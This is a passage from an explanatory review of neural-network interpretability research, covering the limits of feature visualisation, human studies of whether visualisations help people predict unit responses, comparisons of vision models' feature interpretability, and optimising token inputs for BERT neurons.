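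In this simple version, the 100 top-activating examples also all show dogs. But real responses vary, which makes the photographs more informative. Suppose the activations follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 10 for dogs and 9 for bonnets. About 2 dogs and 14 bonnets would then exceed 12, so most of the top 16 photographs would show cars. The frequency of each kind of input affects a dataset search but not ordinary activation maximisation.

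A diversity term can help to find the cars. The program then maximises the sum of two images' activations minus λ times their similarity. If each dog image has an activation of 10 and two of them have a similarity of 0.9, the pair scores 20 − 0.9λ. If a car has an activation of 9 and a similarity of 0.4 to a dog, that pair scores 19 − 0.4λ, which is higher when λ exceeds 2. If the car's activation were only 5, λ would have to exceed 10. With such a heavy penalty, the program might score higher by adding irrelevant details to a second dog. The term is therefore more likely to reveal an alternative that activates the unit almost as strongly as the maximum.

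*Feature Visualization* includes a real unit of this kind, for which diverse optimisation produced images of cats, foxes and cars. Even a successful set of images doesn't show how often each kind of input occurs. The article also describes a method by Wei and colleagues that could preserve this information. They recorded activations across the training set, grouped them into clusters and optimised an image for the centre of each cluster. For the dog-and-car unit, the cluster sizes would show that cars are far more common.

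### Lower activations in real networks

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that a neuron's highest range of activations accounted for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. Its lower activations often came from very different inputs, which the top inputs did not reliably predict. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts instead of by its strongest one.

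Other researchers divide a unit's activations into ranges and label each range separately. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that the same unit can match different concepts in different ranges. Someone who looks only at exceptionally high activations may therefore judge a network uninterpretable when its lower activations would make sense to people, or interpretable when they would not.

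These lower activations could still be noise that doesn't affect the network's predictions. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis, tested this by masking one range of activations at a time in the last layer before the classifier. Masking the narrow top range changed the predictions about as much as masking the other ranges did. This shows that the network uses more than its highest activations. It doesn't show that every activation matters equally, because the top range may contain far fewer activations than the others. Some ranges had labels, such as "sky or blue", that were nearly the same for most neurons, and the thesis treats the activations in these ranges as unspecialised and less important.

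An image that maximises a unit's activation doesn't show how the unit responds to similar images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched around reference images for 12 output units of a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples. For each unit, the search found images close to the reference that silenced the unit, and others very different from it that kept the activation at the same level. This held whether the reference was a generated image that maximised the unit or a photograph that strongly activated it.

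### What a maximum can guarantee

A pure dog detector and the dog-and-car unit could have the same visualisation but behave differently on thousands of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues base their definition of unreliability on this kind of mismatch. Their written definition is that a method is unreliable if one can change a unit's visualisation without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. Their formula describes the converse, in which two units share a visualisation but behave differently. They also showed that someone with access to a network can deliberately alter it to make its visualisations misleading.

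They then asked when a visualisation is guaranteed to predict a unit's response to new images. In their setting, the viewer receives the exact images that activate the unit most and least, along with both activation values. Pixel values and activations all lie between 0 and 1. The viewer may use any rule to predict the unit's response from this information, and they measure the rule by its largest error on any image.

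Always guessing the midpoint of the two activations gives an error of at most half the difference between them. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, without strong assumptions about the unit, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. Their argument works even for a one-pixel image. Suppose the activation is lowest, 0, at a pixel value of 0.2 and highest, 1, at 0.8. One possible unit stays at 0 until the pixel reaches 0.5 and then climbs to 1 at 0.8. Another starts climbing at 0.2, reaches 1 at 0.5 and stays there. Both fit the visualisation, but at 0.5 one gives 0 and the other gives 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A ReLU network can compute either function exactly.

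The table shows what the viewer can predict under different assumptions. An affine function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can predict its activation approximately? | Can tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It is piecewise affine | No | No |
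| It never decreases, or never increases, as pixel values rise | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No, the error can be a quarter of the range | No |
| Its slope is below a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine with one input, or constant | Yes, exactly | Yes |

The result for affine units depends on how the search limits the image. With length fixed, the best image for the earlier two-pixel unit, 3x₁ − x₂, was proportional to its weights. If pixels are limited only to values between 0 and 1, this unit and 1 + 2x₁ − 2x₂ have the same best and worst images, and each image produces the same activation in both units.

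The theorem concerns the worst case, so a single badly predicted image rules out a guarantee. It also covers trained networks only in a broad sense, because the training data can be chosen to suit the proof. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn, but they leave open how often this happens with real photographs. The theorem is therefore compatible with experiments in which people predict some units' responses better than chance. Similar reasoning applies to top-activating examples, since two functions can share their ten highest peaks and still differ greatly near them.

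### Proposed remedies

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods, including real examples. They also suggest that developers of new visualisation methods compare how a network processes their images with how it processes photographs. They think stronger guarantees could come from designing networks with more restricted structure or from moving away from activation maximisation.

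To support the first, they tested whether people find more linear units easier to interpret. They used 84 units in InceptionV1 for which an earlier experiment had measured how well people could predict each unit's responses. Starting from each unit's 20 most activating photographs, they ran activation maximisation and measured how much the gradient turned between steps. For a perfectly linear unit, it wouldn't turn at all. Units whose gradients turned less at the start tended to be easier to interpret (rank correlation −0.36). The relationship weakened over the full 512 steps, and a second measure, the distance of the search path from a straight line, showed no relationship (0.02). The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it doesn't show that training a network to be more linear would make its units easier to interpret.

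VITAL already moves away from maximisation. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that methods which guide an image generator with a text prompt lose information when they reduce an image to words. It proposes a generative method, EnergyDPS, to avoid this loss.

A generative model could also help with the dog-and-car unit if the program drew many images at random instead of seeking one maximum. Suppose it draws each image with a probability proportional to p(x)·exp(β·a(x)), where p(x) is how common the image is, a(x) is the unit's activation and β sets how much activation counts. Bonnets are a hundred times as common as dog faces, but a dog face's extra point of activation multiplies its probability by exp(β). Cars would therefore make up most of the sample if β were below about 4.6, and a larger β would again produce mostly dogs.

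## Do visualisations help people predict a unit's response?

A visualisation might help people make good predictions most of the time, even if it can't guarantee correct ones. Researchers test this by showing people images for a unit and asking how the unit will respond to new photographs. They get the correct answers by running the network. Doshi-Velez and Kim introduced this kind of test, called forward simulation, in 2017.

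Asking people whether an image looks meaningful is simpler, but there is no correct answer to compare their opinions with. Görgün and colleagues asked participants how well a generated image reflected a given word and, in another part of the study, how well the images for a unit inside the network matched photographs that strongly activate it. Both questions measure resemblance. In the earlier example of a unit that detects only grass, a realistic picture of a cow in a field could match those photographs well, but it would still lead people to expect the wrong response to an empty lawn.

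### A forced-choice trial

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people can predict the activations of units inside a network, where earlier studies had asked about its final decisions. They used InceptionV1 and treated each channel as a unit, averaging its activation over all positions in the image. A standard trial has four parts:

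1. On one side of the screen, the participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate the unit. On the other side are nine that activate it as little as possible. The references are either all photographs or all images generated with the 2017 recipe.
2. In the middle are two new photographs, called queries. One of them activates the unit strongly and the other hardly at all.
3. The participant chooses the query that they think activates the unit strongly, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. There is no time limit.
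4. The program shows which query was correct.

For example, the strongly activating references might show fur and the others might show buildings. If the queries are a bear and a bridge, the participant should choose the bear. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how helpful the images could be at best, so they made the choice easy. For each unit, they ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by activation, then took one query from the top 110 and the other from the bottom 20. They also included catch trials, in which one query was a copy of a reference image, to check that participants were paying attention. In the first experiment, participants got 2 of 180 catch trials wrong.

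### Generated images and photographs compared

The first experiment tested ten people who knew about convolutional networks, using 45 units. The second tested 23 people on 80 units and varied the number of reference images. The same research group later repeated the main comparison online with 260 people, each of whom saw only one kind of reference image. An appendix to *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes this online experiment.

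| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with generated images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (10 people) | 9 strongly and 9 weakly activating | 82% | 92% |
| Second (23 people) | 9 strongly and 9 weakly activating | 72% | 91% |
| Second (23 people) | 1 strongly activating | 65% | 73% |
| Online repeat (260 people) | 9 strongly and 9 weakly activating | 65% | 84% |

Participants in the first experiment were close to 50% accurate on trials without reference images. The generated images therefore helped, but photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline, helped more. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

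Guessing makes the gap between generated images and photographs look smaller than it is. If a participant knows the answer in a share *k* of the trials and guesses in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus 1. On this simple model, participants in the first experiment knew the answer 64% of the time with generated images and 84% of the time with photographs, compared with 30% and 68% in the online repeat.

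In the second experiment, 10 experts and 13 lay people did not differ significantly in accuracy, although a modest difference could easily go undetected in a group this small. Both groups did better with photographs than with visualisations.

Published visualisations often show units that researchers chose for looking interpretable. To test whether such units are representative, Borowski and colleagues included nine hand-picked units in the first experiment, along with 36 random ones. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units. The difference was not significant for either kind of reference image alone, but it was significant when the researchers combined the two (p = 0.035). Photographs helped more than generated images even for the hand-picked units.

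Before the main trials, participants rated how intuitively the generated images explained a unit's top photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100. Ratings varied widely from person to person, and the average was about neutral, even though all three units rated came from a published selection of interpretable ones. Some participants later said that the generated images were exhausting to interpret.

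One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the queries are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how networks respond to natural inputs. That is reasonable, but the result doesn't show which references would better predict responses to unusual or artificial images.

The generated reference images also activated the units about ten times as much as the photographs did. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers tried stopping the optimisation once an image reached the activation of a top photograph. This was not practical because the resulting images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

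The weakly activating references cause a different problem. A few participants said they sometimes found the answer by ruling out the query that resembled these references, and *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) later pointed out that some trials can be solved by this kind of grouping without understanding the unit. This strategy probably doesn't explain the advantage of photographs, because participants also did better with photographs in the second experiment when the researchers left out the weakly activating references.

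### Causes and correlates

*Feature Visualization* defends generated images by arguing that optimisation separates what causes a unit's response from what merely tends to accompany the cause. The forced-choice task barely tests this advantage. Suppose the unit in the earlier snowboarder example responds to the board. A participant who wrongly concludes that it detects snow will still choose a photograph of a snowboarder over one of a kitchen. To expose the mistake, the researcher has to change the photograph, for example by covering the snowboard.

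Zimmermann and colleagues designed such a test. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering about a sixth of the image. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For the snowboard unit, this would be the copy with the snowboard still visible.

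The experiment covered 18 units in InceptionV1, and 323 crowdworkers took part. The analysis used 50 people in each of five groups, all of whom had passed checks on their attention and understanding. Each group saw different reference images, all of them strongly activating:

| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Generated images | 67–68% |
| Photographs, a mixture of photographs and generated images, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

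All the groups with reference images did better than the group without them, but generated images had no significant advantage over the alternatives. The margins of error were about 3 to 5 percentage points for each group, so the study could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the two researchers who led the study took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers.

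Much of the participants' accuracy may have had little to do with the unit. Always choosing the copy with the more uniform area covered gave the correct answer 63% of the time. Three of the researchers, ignoring the unit, chose the copy that left the photograph's main object more visible, and they were also right 63% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right in 70% of trials, a higher accuracy than any group of crowdworkers achieved. Individual participants couldn't combine their answers in this way, but the comparison suggests that the reference images helped them little beyond common sense.

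The test is imprecise because a square of fixed size can cover some snow along with the snowboard, or only part of the snowboard. Participants tended to do better when the two copies' activations were further apart, so some trials may have been hard because both squares had similar effects. More precise edits to the photographs might still reveal an advantage for generated images, but this experiment does not support the claim that they help people identify causes.

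### The study of MACO

Both experiments used the 2017 recipe, so another method might give better results. Fel and colleagues tested MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency at its average in natural images, with a version of the covered-patch task. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. The remaining 174 had seen images from the 2017 recipe, images from MACO with or without its transparency map, or no reference images. Everyone answered 57 questions, one for each combination of 19 output categories and three networks.

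In a pilot with 42 people, even participants without reference images were right 83% of the time, because the square that left the activation highest often covered only background, which made the answer obvious. In the main study, Fel and colleagues instead placed this square on another object or on a different part of the same object.

The study reports its results as differences in log-odds, where the odds are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The table converts these differences into odds ratios. To illustrate their size, the last column shows the accuracy each ratio would imply if the group without reference images had been right 60% of the time. These percentages are not results from the study.

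| Reference images | Odds of a correct answer, compared with no images | Accuracy if the group without images scored 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipe | 1.3 times (not significant) | 66% |
| MACO with transparency map | 2.0 times | 75% |
| MACO without transparency map | 2.5 times | 79% |

Both versions of MACO did significantly better than the 2017 recipe, and the difference between the two versions was not significant. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people to understand deeper networks but the older method does not. Their claim about the older method is too strong, because a difference that isn't significant may still be real. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from 60% to 67% with generated images, which also multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3. The two studies' estimates of how much the 2017 recipe helps are therefore fairly close, although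 only one was statistically significant.

MACO's success is harder to interpret because all the units were in the output layer, where each stands for a known category, such as "peacock", "broccoli" or "hot dog". A participant who recognises a peacock in the generated images can choose the copy in which more of the peacock is visible. The word "peacock" might have helped as much, but no group was given category names or photographs as references. The study shows that MACO's images convey the category better than the older ones do, but it didn't test whether they help with units inside the network that nobody has named, or whether they are better than photographs.

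*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which also reports the study, suggests a parallel experiment with meaningful directions in activation space instead of individual neurons. Adding a group that sees photographs would also show whether a newer method closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

### Separating the explanation from the unit

A participant's score depends on the reference images and the queries as well as the unit, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the unit is hard to understand. In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, only four of ten people answered correctly for one unit when they saw generated images, but nine did when they saw photographs. For another unit, these results were reversed. Ten answers is a very small sample, and these were the most extreme of 45 cases. But if the differences are real, someone who had used only one kind of image would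 have wrongly concluded that one of the units was hard to understand.

The averages support the same conclusion. In the first task, accuracy on the same units rose by 10 points when photographs replaced generated images. The network didn't change, so the improvement must come from the reference images. The same reasoning applies to MACO's advantage over the 2017 recipe.

In the task with covered patches, by contrast, accuracy differed more between units than between kinds of reference image. One of the easier units seemed to respond to yellow and black, which participants could spot in both the references and the queries. For a harder unit, it was unclear what the images had in common. The researchers based these descriptions on their own inspection, so they can't rule out that a better explanation would make the harder unit understandable. Comparisons between whole networks have the same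 problem, and must at least use the same kind of reference image for every network.

High scores can also be misleading. The dog-and-car unit described earlier might have nine dogs as its references and another dog as the strongly activating query. A participant would choose correctly without learning that the unit also responds to cars. Borowski and colleagues' 92% is therefore evidence that photographs help people recognise what activates a unit most, but little evidence that they help people predict its response to the thousands of images that activate it moderately. They planned further tests with queries whose activations are closer together.

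## Which vision models have features that people understand?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used harder tests to compare networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They asked whether more weights and more training data make individual units easier to understand, and they had two reasons to think so. Networks trained on larger datasets make decisions that are more like people's, and a larger network has more units for its features, so it may need less superposition.

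### Nine networks compared

They ran the forced-choice task on 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine networks. These ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a much newer convolutional network with 89 million. The others included a vision transformer, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, and two networks trained on 400 million captioned images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million photographs. Thirty people answered for each unit.

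With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. ConvNeXt and the transformers scored slightly below GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were not easier to interpret. Zimmermann and his co-authors tested enough units to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so scale could still have a smaller effect.

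Photographs also helped more than generated images in all seven networks where the study compared them. The gap was smaller for the ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, whose generated images helped people significantly more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers did not generate images for the transformers. They found that the method from Ghiasi and colleagues relied on a step that adds large-scale noise, which they thought amounted to a random search for activating images. When they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible.

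They then made the task harder for two networks by taking the query photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations instead of using the most extreme ones. The references stayed the same. Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile, and with generated images it fell almost to chance. The units that people found easiest in the original task were not reliably the easiest in the harder one. The 80% figure therefore mostly reflects how well people recognise a unit's strongest inputs.

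One objection is that the harder task is unfair if moderate activations come from different content than the references show. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that each unit's activations form a single smooth hump, with no separate peak at high activations. But the overlapping bell curves for dogs and cars in the earlier example would also merge into one hump, so a single hump doesn't rule out different content. Even if the content does change, the low scores are fair, because the references leave out much of what the unit does.

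### Single units and learned directions

All of these tests evaluated single channels. If a network's features are directions that don't line up with its channels, low scores may be due to the choice of channels rather than the network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents evidence of this in AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. Explanations based on the principal components of its activations did better than explanations of single neurons.

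*Local vs distributed representations* (2024) tested the idea on a larger scale. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues later revised the study as *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), and the final version had 481 participants. They began with 80 units in ResNet50. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to split the layer's activations on those photographs into a few directions. This method approximates a table of activations A by a product UWᵀ, where W holds the directions and U holds their strengths in each input. Like an SAE, it minimises the reconstruction error, ‖A − UWᵀ‖². But it requires every number in U and W to be zero or positive, instead of penalising active features. This requirement tends to make both U and W sparse.

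The researchers kept the direction that was most often the strongest. One group of participants then saw photographs that activated the unit, and another group saw photographs that activated the direction. For the dog-and-car unit, the first group might see a mixture of dogs and car bonnets, while the second might see only bonnets.

In the first experiment, participants could sometimes answer just by ruling out the query that resembled the weakly activating references. The later experiments matched the categories of the weakly activating photographs to those of the strongly activating ones as closely as possible. The third experiment used VGG16, an older convolutional network.

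| Network and task | Correct with single units | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard references | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did significantly better with directions than with single units each time, and in ResNet50 the gap grew from about 5 points to 9 when the categories matched. In both networks, people found directions from deeper layers easier, but single units showed no significant trend with depth. After looking through the trials, however, the researchers judged that matching the categories had only partly removed the shortcut.

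The design also favours directions, because it keeps only one per unit and discards whatever else activates the unit. The experiments show that the parts of a mixed unit can be easier to understand than the whole, but not how easy a full dictionary for a layer would be to understand, which the researchers leave to future work.

To check that the directions affected the network's output, the researchers set each one to zero and measured the drop in the logit. The 2024 version of *Local vs distributed representations* reported that networks relied significantly more on directions than on single units. The revised analysis showed no significant difference in ResNet50 and only a small one in VGG16.

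ResNet50 scored significantly higher than VGG16 when directions were tested, but the two networks did not differ significantly when single units were tested. ResNet50's directions were spread across more units, as one would expect if it had more superposition. The nine networks in the 2023 study had similar scores, but a test of directions might therefore reveal differences between them.

### What the weakly activating references give away

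*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a 2026 paper by Colin, Goetschalckx, Serre and Oliver, reports a more basic problem with the forced-choice task. The researchers replaced the strongly activating references in trials from the 2023 study with photographs from the middle of the ranking, at about position 25,000 of 50,000. These photographs reveal almost nothing about the unit, so people should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1–62.0%) and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32 (51.3–55.9%).

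The same shortcut probably explains this, because participants could still see the weakly activating references. People in Borowski and colleagues' experiment had scored close to 50% when they saw no references.

Because this shortcut helps more for one network than for the other, their raw scores are not comparable. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32, at 83% against 80%. After subtracting the new baselines, ViT-B/32 is ahead, at about 26 points above its baseline against 23 for ResNet-50. Another reasonable correction is to divide each network's gain by the largest gain it could have made. ResNet-50 gained 57.5% of a possible 40 points, and ViT-B/32 gained 56.9% of a possible 46.4, so the two are practically tied. The control shows that the original ranking was unreliable, but it doesn't establish the opposite one.

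### Pointing to a feature and describing it

The 2026 paper replaces the forced choice, which people can answer by ruling out the wrong query, with two other tasks. Localisability measures whether someone can predict where a feature is active in a new photograph. Semanticity measures whether they can describe the feature in words.

The researchers tested six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from images with category labels, which is called supervised training. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images and serve as a starting point for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. All four are the same size as ViT-B.

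For each network, the researchers trained an SAE on the last layer, with 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for the others. They picked one photograph for each of 559 broad categories, then selected the three features that contributed most to a simple classifier's prediction for that photograph. This gave 1,677 trials per network, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features. Using the same photographs for every network made the features more comparable than a random sample would have been. The researchers tested many features once each, rather than a few repeatedly, because a pilot had shown that this gives a more stable average for a network.

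Participants saw three things for each feature:

- an image generated with MACO
- the nine photographs that activated the feature most
- a heatmap for each photograph, showing where the feature was active.

The heatmaps came from RISE, an attribution method that covers random parts of an image many times and records how the activation changes. In the localisability task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. In the semanticity task, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis used about 13,400 answers from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

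### Scoring a click

To score a click, the program first computes a RISE heatmap for the new photograph. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked pixel's, and *m* the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

s = 0.5 · p/m if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

A click on the most active pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel with the mean value scores 0.5. A click at the 85th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75 if the mean lies at the 70th percentile, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35/0.50 = 0.85 if the mean lies at the 50th. The mean usually lies at a high percentile when a few pixels are very active and the rest are not, so a click at the same percentile scores lower for a concentrated feature than for a diffuse one.

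Random clicking averages 0.5, the score the researchers describe as chance, only when the mean lies at the 50th percentile. If the mean is at the 70th percentile, 70% of random clicks fall below it and average 0.25, and the other 30% average 0.75, which gives an overall average of 0.40. This puts networks with concentrated features at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why such networks scored well.

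However, many people with no better idea would probably click on the main object rather than at random, which could raise scores more for some networks than for others. A control with uninformative explanations would measure this effect, but the paper reports one only for the older forced-choice task, where it revealed the problem.

### Results for six transformers

Semanticity has two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity, as measured by CLIP, between a description and small crops around the most active spot in each of the nine photographs. Descriptions paired with images for other features average 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, as measured by a language model that compares sentences. The table shows the median scores, the average confidence and each network's accuracy on ImageNet. The accuracy figures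 come from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a short companion paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre.

| Network | Localisability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 78.2 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 78.9 |
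| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 84 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 83.9 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 78.2 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 80 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on localisability, plausibility and agreement. The researchers speculate that foundation models learn "superhuman" features, which are useful for a task but hard for people to understand.

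A simpler possibility is that the test favours supervised networks. It selects features by their importance for ImageNet categories, and a network trained on category labels may well have features that match nameable objects. The comparison also relies on only one supervised network of the right size. ViT-S and ViT-B, both supervised, differ by almost 6 points on localisability, and ViT-B's lead over CLIP and DINOv3 is only slightly larger.

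The scores are also uncertain because the clicks were judged against heatmaps, which are themselves estimates of where a feature is active. The researchers rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from HSIC, another attribution method. ViT-B remained first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and both DINOv3 and CLIP overtook ViT-S. DINOv2 and SigLIP had the lowest scores with either method, so the finding that they score poorly is better supported than the general claim about foundation models.

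The plausibility scores rely on CLIP, which is also one of the networks being tested. To check for bias, the researchers repeated the scoring with six other networks that compare images with text. ViT-B stayed ahead of the four foundation models and SigLIP stayed last every time, though the order in between sometimes changed. All these scoring networks compare the description with the photographs rather than with the feature, so a description of something that merely appears alongside the feature could still score well.

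The SAEs could also have distorted the comparison, since training one again from a different random start recovered only 50–84% of its features. Restricting the analysis to the recovered features changed each network's localisability by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised networks stayed ahead. But the study covers only the last layer, and a test of every layer could produce a different ranking. In the 2023 comparison, the two networks trained on captions had later layers that were clearly easier to interpret than their early ones. This pattern was much weaker in the same designs trained on ImageNet.

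DINOv2's features, which other researchers have treated as a good example of interpretability, received the highest average confidence ratings but came last on localisability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. This shows that asking people whether they understand a feature is a poor substitute for testing them, although the confidence ratings differ too little between networks to show that DINOv2's features are especially misleading. Automatic measures are not yet a safe substitute either, since Chiaburu and colleagues found that the established ones for SAEs in image models do not correlate with one another.

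### What goes with a higher score

The researchers looked for properties of the six networks that correlate with interpretability. They found no significant correlation between interpretability and how well the networks classify images, divide them into labelled regions or group the parts of an object, and concluded that interpretability is largely independent of capability.

Six networks are too few to support that conclusion. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant, and several of the non-significant ones were large and negative, including −0.77 between plausibility and performance at labelling regions. These results do not rule out a trade-off in which more capable networks have features that are harder to understand.

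The closest match was with locality, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. The researchers measured it by applying the Hoyer index to the heatmaps:

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√n − 1)

Here *n* is the number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a four-pixel heatmap, (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 0, (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.59 and (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1. The correlation across the six networks was 0.91 with localisability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. A plausible reason is that a small active region gives people something definite to look at, while they have to guess what the parts of a large one have in common.

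The locality index ignores position, so two active pixels at opposite corners score the same as two adjacent ones. A separate measure of whether the active pixels form groups correlated significantly only with agreement. Locality is also computed from the same RISE heatmaps that determine the localisability scores and the crops for plausibility. If RISE gives blurred heatmaps for some networks, both locality and the scores could fall for that reason alone. Agreement is less exposed to this problem because its scoring doesn't use heatmaps, although participants still saw them.

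The other property was coarse-grained alignment, which measures whether a network's similarities between very different things match people's judgements, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one of two datasets, it correlated significantly with all three scores, including a correlation of 0.84 with localisability. Alignment on finer distinctions, such as those between species of butterfly, did not.

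Localisability correlates more strongly with coarse-grained alignment (0.84) than with ImageNet accuracy (−0.48), but this difference depends partly on the choice of statistic. The paper describes these figures as rank correlations, but they match the published scores only as ordinary (Pearson) correlations. The rank correlations are about 0.77 for alignment and −0.75 for accuracy, which are almost equally strong, and neither is significant.

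Locality may also be a poor guide to which individual features people understand. Zimmermann and colleagues had tested a similar idea in 2023, that units are easier to understand when their activity has a clear peak in one place. Within each convolutional network, people's accuracy correlated only weakly with the local contrast of a unit's activity (from −0.24 to 0.14). The two results don't contradict each other, because this study tested single channels with the forced-choice task. But a pattern across the averages of six networks need not hold for the features inside one of them.

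A stronger test would change only the locality of a network's features during training. The comparison between DINOv3 and DINOv2 comes closest. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2 on localisability with about the same ImageNet accuracy. But the two networks also differ in other ways, including the size of their image patches, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of locality.

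## Finding the text that a feature responds to

Gradient ascent can turn a pixel gradually from green to red, and every shade along the way is a valid colour. But Bäuerle and Wexler point out in *What does BERT dream of?* (2020) that nothing lies between the words "green" and "red". The only way to change a language model's input is to add, remove or swap whole tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

Gradient ascent can adjust a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token in the network. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has only about 30,000 tokens in a 768-dimensional embedding space, so a small step away from one token's embedding almost never lands on another's. Replacing the result with the nearest token can lose most of the feature's activation.

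Searching over real tokens has a different problem, because the sequence that activates a feature most is likely to be gibberish, much as unconstrained image optimisation produces noise. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 5 × 10⁵³ sequences of 12 tokens, and hardly any of them are sentences.

### Optimising a mixture of words

One approach starts with a mixture of tokens at each position and gradually narrows it to a single token. The input at each position is an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by softmax(z/T). The search adjusts the scores *z* while the temperature T falls. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but at T = 0.25 the first token has 98% of the weight. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) applied a version with added randomness, called Gumbel-softmax, to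 a small model of language and images. They found phrases that activated neurons more strongly than any in a collection of text.

The same method was unreliable on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started from one of the ten sentences in a large collection that most activated a neuron, so the search only had to improve on a good example. One successful run raised the activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570 and turned the sentence into gibberish, but other runs ended below their starting point. In one failed run, the best word for a position, "hands", had a very low weight early on, and the falling temperature then ruled it out. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the words with the most similar embeddings, so the gradient gave little indication that "for" was nearby.

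In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) dropped the requirement that the input become a word. Feature textualisation optimises an unrestricted vector in place of a single word, then looks for words with similar embeddings. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit".

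One experiment tested 924 neurons across BERT's 12 layers. The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best single word for each neuron. But the vectors didn't resemble words. Their average similarity to the closest word was 0.124, and for 99.7% of the neurons, that word was not the one that activated the neuron most.

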